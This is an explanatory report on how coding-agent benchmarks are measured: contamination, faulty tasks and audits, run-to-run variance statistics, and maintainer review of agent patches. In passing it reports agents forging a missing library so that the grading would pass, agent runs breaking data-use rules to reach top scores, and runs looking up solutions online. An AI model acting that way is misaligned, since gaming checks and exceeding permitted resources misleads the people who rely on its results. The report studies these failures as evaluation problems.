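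*BenchChecker* (2026) attempts such an estimate. Excluding the tasks it classed as contaminated lowered the resolve rates of the ten leading agents on Verified by up to 11.8% of their original value. Every agent's rate fell by more than 20% on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, while the drop was under 10% on quicker bugs. Memorization may therefore help agents most on the longer tasks, which people regard as the best evidence of skill.

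In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared how models did on tasks from before and after the start of that year and found little difference for most models. But the models solved less than 5% of either group, so the comparison had little chance of revealing the problem.

Some tasks include their own solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the issue text or its comments contained the solution for 32.67% of the successful patches they examined. For example, a user who reports the leap-year bug might well paste in the corrected rule. Such tasks are realistic, because maintainers do receive reports like this, but solving one shows only that the agent can apply a fix that someone else has worked out.

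### OpenAI's two reversals

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. Progress had slowed, and the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

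The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that the issue did not describe, and another 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI had chosen these tasks because they were hard. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, but the total share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

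OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests hardly checked the new behaviour. For example, one task requires that users can register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. A task from the software tool Flipt has a different fault. Flipt first implemented "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of", and the benchmark's tests predate the fix, so a correct patch fails them.

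In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

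An agent that failed every broken task could score at most 70%. The best agent scored 80.3%, passing 587 of 731 tasks. With 30% of the tasks broken, about 219 are broken and 512 are sound, so it must have passed at least 75 broken tasks and may have passed all 219. It therefore solved between 368 and 512 of the sound tasks, or 72% to 100%, before accounting for any grading errors on those tasks.

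The score does not show how the agent passed the broken tasks. Weak tests let incomplete patches through, and an agent can sometimes guess an unstated name from the surrounding code. It may also have seen the solution in training or looked it up. But broken tasks alone cannot explain the rise over eight months, because they were there from the start.

### How many of Pro's tasks are faulty

Other audits of the same 731 tasks arrived at quite different totals:

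| Source | Tasks | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | 102 (14%) | Tasks revised after public reports of faults |
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 (15%) | Tasks removed because published evidence showed a specific fault |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 (27%) | Broken tasks among 286 that a filter had flagged |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 (34%) | Broken tasks among the same 286 |
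| Aggarwal and Hu | 258 (35%) | Tests that two models considered too strict |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 (66%) | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason |

The lowest totals come from people who relied on faults others had already documented. *One to More, More to One* (2026), for example, describes training experiments scored on the 618 tasks left after removing those with documented faults. The highest total includes 228 tasks in which Dan and colleagues repaired only the grading setup or the description of the environment, often so that fewer irrelevant tests would run. Such a change may not affect most agents' results. The audits differ more in the number of faults they report than in the kind, and nearly all of them report unstated requirements.

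### Repairing the tasks

Scale AI responded with SWE-Bench Pro V2. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks. They could add missing details to the instructions but did not change tests to fit the instructions, and they discarded tasks with faulty tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then checked each rewritten instruction by writing a solution from it alone. The task stayed in the benchmark only if that solution passed the tests.

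The new version also has stricter rules for running the agents. While working, an agent can connect only to the model that drives it. Afterwards, the grading program applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the repository, so changes that the agent made elsewhere in its container no longer count. Under these rules, when Gemini and Claude Opus 5 could not download a library that a task needed, they sometimes forged one. The forged library would have passed under the old grading.

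Of the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 agents tested solved 87.2%. Many of the failures on the old version were evidently caused by flaws in the tasks. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every agent they had tried earlier had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the strongest agents now solve 15 of those 18.

However, the repair changed what the benchmark measures. An instruction that states every value and name in the tests is fairer, but it is more precise than most bug reports. A user who writes "feb 29 broken", for example, leaves the agent to work out what the maintainer would want. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules cannot prevent memorisation, because the repositories and their fixes were public before the models were trained.

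### Fresh, private and newly written tasks

Some benchmarks keep collecting recent issues, because a model cannot have memorised a fix written after its training ended. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which automates every step from finding an issue to setting up the software, so that its developers can keep adding tasks. SWE-rebench also collects issues continuously, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the approach beyond a single programming language. But the tests still come from merged pull requests, so a new issue can have tests as strict as those in Verified. The tasks also have to be replaced regularly, which makes it hard to compare scores from different years.

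Private code avoids publication altogether. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks on code that the vendor licensed from companies. In one, the agent must correct the tax on invoices, with different rules for different businesses and a connection to an outside tax service. Eight agents attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs in total. Their scores are far below those on the repaired public benchmark:

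| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 95.6% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 16.2% |

Ten tasks are too few to show that agents fail at real company work. Eight runs of a task show how consistently an agent handles it, but little about how it would do on other tasks. In the extreme case where an agent always solves some tasks and always fails the rest, 80 runs give no more information than ten, and a score of 38.8% has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Gemini, GLM and Kimi also ran in different harnesses on the two benchmarks. Specific Labs describes its instructions as slightly underspecified, so some correct patches may fail on this benchmark too, and outsiders cannot check because the code is private. Still, the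 results are a reason to doubt that an agent scoring 99% on public tasks would do as well in a company's own repository.

Datacurve took a third approach with DeepSWE, writing its 113 tasks from scratch. According to Epoch AI, the solutions were never submitted to the 91 repositories involved, and each task has a hand-written grader that checks what the program does, regardless of how the agent implemented it. This addresses both contamination and overly strict tests. The reference solutions average 668 lines. When DeepSWE appeared, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 percentage points ahead of the next model, while public leaderboards had shown the top models close together.

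A wider spread does not by itself make a benchmark more accurate. Graders written by hand can contain mistakes, and invented tasks may differ from the ones that users request. Writing the tasks is also expensive, which probably explains why there are only 113. OpenAI nevertheless now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

New benchmarks will have faults of their own, and readers need a way to find out about them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also publish

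- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed;
- which names and other details the tests require without stating them;
- what the publisher did to prevent leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra points out that neither of OpenAI's reversals met this standard, because the company published its totals without saying which tasks it had classed as broken. Other teams therefore could not remove those tasks and recalculate their scores. Companies also advertise results on internal benchmarks that nobody else can examine. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing the benchmark's contents.

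The proposal would take much less work than building a benchmark, and it would help the engineering manager who has only a number in a sales presentation. For public tasks, however, a list of the unstated details that tests require would also reveal answers, and later models may train on it. Publishing only task identifiers and types of fault would reduce this risk. Even with an audit trail, readers would still have to choose between audits that disagree, as those of SWE-Bench Pro do.

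### What the scores still show

Large differences remain after all these corrections. In 2023 the best model resolved about 2% of SWE-bench's tasks, and by 2026 agents were solving more than 80% of Verified and nearly all of the repaired Pro tasks. The versions differ, but none of the measured errors is nearly large enough to explain that change. But a gap of two or three points between leading agents is smaller than the effect of strict tests or contamination, and Dan and colleagues warn against reading small differences near the top of their benchmark as differences in ability.

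A repaired benchmark can still separate cheaper models from stronger ones. Dan and colleagues selected 51 tasks that had caused trouble for several model families, on which agents scored from 52.9% to 98.0%. When several agents solve nearly every task, a buyer can compare their running time and cost.

Dan and colleagues also suggest using the full set to test an agent after every update. If the new version fails a task that all recent agents solve, the developers have good reason to look for a fault, perhaps in a changed edit tool or a broken connection. For this purpose, it matters less that the score is close to 100% or that a model may remember some of the fixes.

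A high score is weaker evidence about how an agent will do on a particular project. It doesn't show whether the agent would succeed on a second run, or whether the maintainers would accept a patch that passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that they often would not. The maintainer of the date library can still use public scores to help choose two or three agents to try on the library's own old bugs.

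## Repeated runs and the statistics of consistency

One SWE-bench task is to add a way to loop over the pages of Django's `Paginator` class. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same model on this task, in the same harness and with random sampling switched off. The outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

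### Why identical runs differ

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most likely token. This happens because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and every later token depends on that choice.

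*WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 outcomes (11.5%) on web development tasks differed between two runs at temperature 0. Turning sampling off in this way can also make an agent perform worse. Bjarnason and colleagues found that with DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, runs typically first diverged at token 56 at temperature 0, instead of token 5, but the setting also lowered the resolve rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

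The agent's environment varies too. A test may time out because the machine is busy, or an installation command may fetch a newer version of a package. Buchanan, Linderman and Re write in *Benchmarks as Software* that test environments drift as the outside software they depend on changes. The model may change as well. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that a company hosting a model can alter the version or the servers behind its name at any time.

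Vague instructions add to the variation because an agent can interpret them differently from run to run. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote the instructions for desktop tasks to state exactly what counted as success. The chance that three GPT-5 runs on a task all succeeded rose from 45% to 58%. The average success rate also rose, from 58% to 68%, so clearer instructions made the tasks easier as well as making the results more consistent.

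### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

*pass@1* is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over the tasks. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If runs are independent and the agent solves a task with probability p, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Both agents in the earlier ten-task example scored 80%, but they differ greatly on these measures:

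| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves every task with probability 0.8 | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

In practice p is unknown, so researchers run each task m times and count the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, they estimate

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

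pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Suppose an agent fixes the leap-year bug in eight of ten runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8^5 would give 33%, but that method overstates pass^k on average because the observed 80% is uncertain.

Real agents fall between the two rows of the table. DeepSWE-preview, in the harness it was trained with, had a pass@1 of 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%. It therefore solved some tasks reliably, but fewer than half as many as its pass@1 would suggest.

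Stronger agents show a similar drop. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 284 tasks from 18 repositories. Each task involved answering questions about code, writing tests or reorganising code without changing its behaviour. GPT-5.4 in Codex had a pass@1 of 43.5% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were close on pass@1 (34.9% and 31.6%) but further apart on pass^3 (22.9% and 14.4%). A language model graded part of each task, so some of the inconsistency may come from the grading.

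### How much scores move between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on all 500 Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points sounds small, but it can hide a lot of inconsistency because successes and failures on different tasks partly cancel out. For N tasks with success probabilities p, the standard deviation of the score is

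√(sum of p(1 − p)) / N

If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 250 of the 500 tasks and a fixed result on the rest, the standard deviation of its overall score is √(250 × 0.25) / 500, or 1.6 percentage points. The overall score therefore barely changes between runs, even though half of the results are random. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that over five runs with GLM-5.1, the overall quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, while 16 of 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. The six SWE-agent runs by Yang and colleagues all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, although the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

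To compare two agents, a researcher has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, d. The number of full benchmark runs needed for each agent is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

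A team that cares about one particular job can't average out random variation across many tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which was larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the harnesses apart would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

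Keeping the best of three attempts still reliably improved the resulting program, but a high pass@k is valuable only to someone who can tell which attempt is good. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A team that kept the highest-scoring attempt would often have chosen a program that broke the rules.

### Results that change on a second run

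In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent's grade on a task changes when the run is repeated. They used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks from 11 fields that grades each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Five models attempted 50 tasks five times each in the same harness. The share of tasks whose grade changed at least once ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the range was 27% to 42% for a different set of agents.

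These figures count a task as unstable even if the agent nearly always solves it. An agent with a 90% chance of success per run will have mixed results across five runs 41% of the time. The figures are also uncertain. In a separate set of runs with Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks, including the same 50, only 25% of tasks changed grade. The difference between the two sets of runs is almost as large as the gap between the most and least stable models, so the figures are weak evidence for ranking the models.

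A recorded pass is often due to luck. In the 87-task set, Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. When a recorded pass proved unstable, the repeats scored lower on average than the original. This is expected, because selecting the passes from a single run favors attempts that went unusually well.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation comes from an agent's setup. The agents wrote code to operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. The researchers varied the main language model, the information given, the time limit, the use of reasoning and the instruction to check the answer. They ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished in some runs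 but not others.

Among serious attempts, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the remaining 53.9% arose between repeats of the same configuration. With all completed runs included, configurations explained 39.4%. If they explain a share r of the variance in single runs, the share for an average of n runs is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For r = 0.461 and five runs, this is 81%, which fits Wiedmann and colleagues' advice to use about five. But r depends on how much the compared configurations differ. Theirs ranged from almost no guidance to a full recipe, and the information given mattered more than the choice of model. Two good coding agents differ much less, so five runs may be far too few to separate them, as the flight-delay experiment shows.

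### Infrastructure noise

The machines that run a benchmark also affect the score. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. When the system stopped any container that exceeded this amount, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. The figure fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% without limits.

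Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount did not significantly change the success rate, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose, and without limits it was six percentage points higher than under the strict limit. The extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large data-analysis packages, which can exhaust a small container's memory before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory, so the limit affects which model looks better.

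The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. Across 227 tasks, each run ten times, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Segato also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure this. He advises being sceptical of any lead below three points unless both agents ran under the same documented conditions.

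Repeating runs does not remove this kind of error. Ten runs on a machine with too little memory give a precise average that is still too low. The benchmark's developers have instead changed the test conditions in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets resources by Segato's method, allows eight hours for every task and includes fixes to 19 tasks, some of which had given erratic results. *DeltaSelect* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for version 2.1 already required at least five trials per task.

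Evaluators must also decide how to count runs that crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded such runs, which made up about 27% of all trials in the Terminal-Bench data it analysed. Excluding them makes sense for comparing models, but a company that wants to know how often its own agent will finish a job should count them, because its servers and connections will sometimes fail too.

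### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues turned their four properties into twelve metrics, most of which run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. Four of the formulas show the approach:

- *Outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.
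- *Prompt robustness* is the success rate with reworded instructions divided by the rate with the original ones, capped at 1.
- *Predictability* is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². Here c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 on that task.
- *Safety* is 1 minus the probability that the agent breaks a rule times the average severity of the violations.

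The two agents with an 80% success rate score 1 and 0.36 on outcome consistency. But an agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside the success rate. For example, in *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests improvements to code that leave its function unchanged, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero in all five runs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files, and the part of τ-bench they used has 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Neither benchmark involves software repositories. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made some tool calls fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

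Reliability improved slightly overall, mostly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failed tool calls and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded.

Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones. A coding agent with this weakness might state 80% confidence in every patch, and 80% of the patches might be correct, but the maintainer would still not know which patches to reject.

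It is uncertain how far these results apply to coding agents, which can often run tests to check their work. Repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE Atlas confirm that coding agents are inconsistent too, but those runs did not cover rewording or stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness per benchmark and had a language model judge safety violations.

### How many clean runs a strong claim needs

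Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 such trials the bound is 1%, so they support no claim stronger than "under 1%". A maintainer who tries an agent on ten old bugs and gets ten correct patches can rule out only failure rates above about 26% (the approximation gives 30%). One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 474 trials in total, with no further failures.

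The calculation assumes independent trials, and tasks from one repository are not independent. They share code, tests, installation steps and conventions. An agent that understands how the date library represents time zones may get every related task right, while one that misunderstands it may get them all wrong. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (b − 1) × r

where b is the number of tasks per repository and r is the correlation between outcomes on two tasks from the same repository. For 300 tasks from six repositories, with 50 from each and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. The 300 tasks then carry about as much information as 51 independent ones, and a clean record supports only "under 6%".

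The bound also applies only to the version of the agent and the kind of work tested, so a bound measured on bug fixes does not apply to database migrations.

Rare, severe failures are even harder to rule out. If an agent deletes important data once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 97% chance that 300 trials won't reveal it, yet a large company could give its agents 10,000 tasks in a few weeks. Rabanser and colleagues cite a far stricter target from aviation, where the US regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without such an error. Testing alone cannot do this, so safety engineers also study how a system could fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of possible failures in reactors.

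More benchmark runs cannot show how often an agent causes a failure that the test environment makes impossible. A typical SWE-bench container holds a copy of one repository and has no live customer database, so an agent could complete a million tasks there without ever being able to delete a customer database.

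## Review of agents' patches by maintainers and engineers

An agent could fix the leap-year bug correctly in every run and still submit a patch that the maintainer sends back. It might copy the century rule into three functions instead of writing it once, or reformat half of `dates.py`. Hidden tests rarely detect such faults. *Mergeability* is a broader standard than passing tests. A patch meets it if the people responsible for the project would accept the patch, given its correctness, design, style, tests and scope.

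There are two main ways to measure whether agents' patches meet maintainers' standards. Maintainers can review finished patches, as they did for the evaluation group METR. They can also write down their criteria in advance, so that software can apply them to any number of new patches. Cognition took the second approach.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with five models: the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

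The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31, covering 27 issues, had failed. METR counted all other failed patches as rejections without review. It included the 31 to check this assumption, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. However, METR did not choose the 31 at random, and Aggarwal and Hu's later audit found many more wrongly rejected patches in Verified. If the tests failed some mergeable patches, METR's figures slightly understate the agents' performance.

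The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their repositories restored to the state they were in before each fix. METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written a patch. For each patch, the maintainers accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards a mergeable patch. Continuous integration does not work in such old copies, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents, because the harness's instructions did not include writing any.

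### A baseline from human patches

Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, so some rejections are weak evidence of a patch's quality. To measure this, METR mixed the agents' patches with 47 reference patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the reference patches, and METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline. If maintainers would accept an agent's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The hidden-test score needs no adjustment because every reference patch passes those tests.

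On average, the maintainers' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together reveal the averages behind them. If T is the share of tasks on which a patch passed the tests and M the share on which maintainers accepted it, then

T − M = 34.9

T − M / 0.68 = 24.2

About 58% of the agent patches passed the tests, and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the agent patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

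The baseline rests on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins do not include the resulting uncertainty. A 95% interval for the baseline acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some reference patches from their projects' history, which would have raised the baseline and made the gap look too wide. Neither problem seems large enough to eliminate the gap.

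Most rejected patches needed more than minor fixes. The maintainers rated about 85% of the reference patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR's figures imply that agents reached that level on about 34% of tasks. Even a maintainer willing to do the remaining 20% of the work would get a usable patch on far fewer tasks than the 58% test score suggests.

### Reasons for rejection

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not resolve the issue or had bugs. Others resolved it but broke something else. A third group worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Extra tests like those Wang and colleagues generated can expose the first two kinds of fault, but not verbosity or ignored conventions.

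The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted, but on many tasks where earlier patches had failed the tests, its patches had only quality faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality.

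GPT-5 passed the tests with 61 patches and Sonnet 4.5 with 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 50 minutes and GPT-5 one of 39 minutes when judged by the hidden tests, but these fell to eight minutes and two minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take people a similar amount of time, so METR had to extrapolate. Still, comparing the two models by resolve rate alone would miss most of the difference between them.

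### Weak evidence of a widening gap

From model to model, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. If that is a real trend, benchmarks overstate progress as well as the current level of performance. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. It also depends on which models are in the sample. Without GPT-5, which did not lead the benchmark when it came out, the difference is 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

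Results for the three projects disagree as well:

| Repository | Adjusted gap between tests and maintainers | How much faster test scores rose per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 points | −12.1 points (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points | 21.4 points (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 points | 23.7 points (10.5) |

In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores, though not significantly. The gap between the two scores appears in all three projects, but its size varies a lot. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the pytest result could reflect a demanding project or a demanding reviewer.

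### One attempt and no feedback

Each agent submitted once and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch and resubmit it. So METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable patches. It thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality faults. For example, a line in `AGENTS.md` about the project's naming rules might have kept some patches from being rejected.

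The study also used a single harness and small, old issues, whose reference patches change about 17 lines on average. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was well behind the best models by December 2026, so the 24-point gap does not describe current agents. METR adds that projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code.

### FrontierCode: criteria written in advance

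Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released the benchmark FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers built its 150 tasks from 36 repositories they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on tests and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

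For every task, the maintainer wrote a list of weighted criteria. Some are *blockers*, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Suppose the blockers for the leap-year task carry 80 of 100 points, and clear naming and readability carry 20. A correct patch with confusing names would score 80%. The divisible-by-four patch would score zero, even with tidy code, if one of the blockers covers the year 1900.

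The grading program checks the criteria in several ways:

- It runs hidden tests for behaviour, and the project's own build and style checks.
- It runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail.
- It limits which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change.
- On open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and structure that the agent chose.
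- For qualities such as readability, a language model reads the patch and gives a score.

Running the agent's tests on the old code exposes tests that check nothing new, because they pass there too. A test for "2024-02-28", for example, would pass on the old date library. A test for "2024-02-29" would fail on the old library, as required, but it would pass with both the correct repair and the divisible-by-four one. Adapting the hidden tests should prevent false rejects like the one over `get_annotation` in the Pylint task, but a model could adapt them too loosely and let a wrong patch through.

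Each task author tried to cheat the grading with an incomplete patch, then wrote a valid patch unlike the reference to see whether it would fail. The author also wrote four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading accuracy over older benchmarks, but they describe this figure in one place as a reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications compared with several benchmarks.

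### A blocker over a warning message

The criteria can be strict. In one task, the C++ project jsonschema required all warnings to be printed with its `LOG_WARNING()` function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` could send the first line to a different place from the rest.

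That objection is reasonable, and no test of the program's current behaviour would detect the problem. In an ordinary review, though, the maintainer would leave a comment and the contributor would fix it in a minute. FrontierCode gives the patch zero, the same score as a patch that does nothing. A low score can therefore mean that the agents' patches are far from acceptable or that many of them need only a minor fix.

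### Scores from June to October

FrontierCode's scores depend heavily on the version and the subset of tasks. At launch, its three nested subsets were Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), Main (the 100 hardest) and Extended (all 150). Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reported the level with the best average, which slightly favours models that offer more levels. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. GPT-5.5 was second on Diamond with 6.3%.

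The 13.4% score is for tasks selected for being hard. If every task counts equally and Opus 4.8's best scores all came at the same effort level, the three scores imply about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50.

Version 1.1 kept Main and Extended and gave a score of zero to runs that had looked up a solution online. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used the Main subset to advertise the company's coding model, SWE-2. The model scored 50.0%, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, at 64% lower cost.

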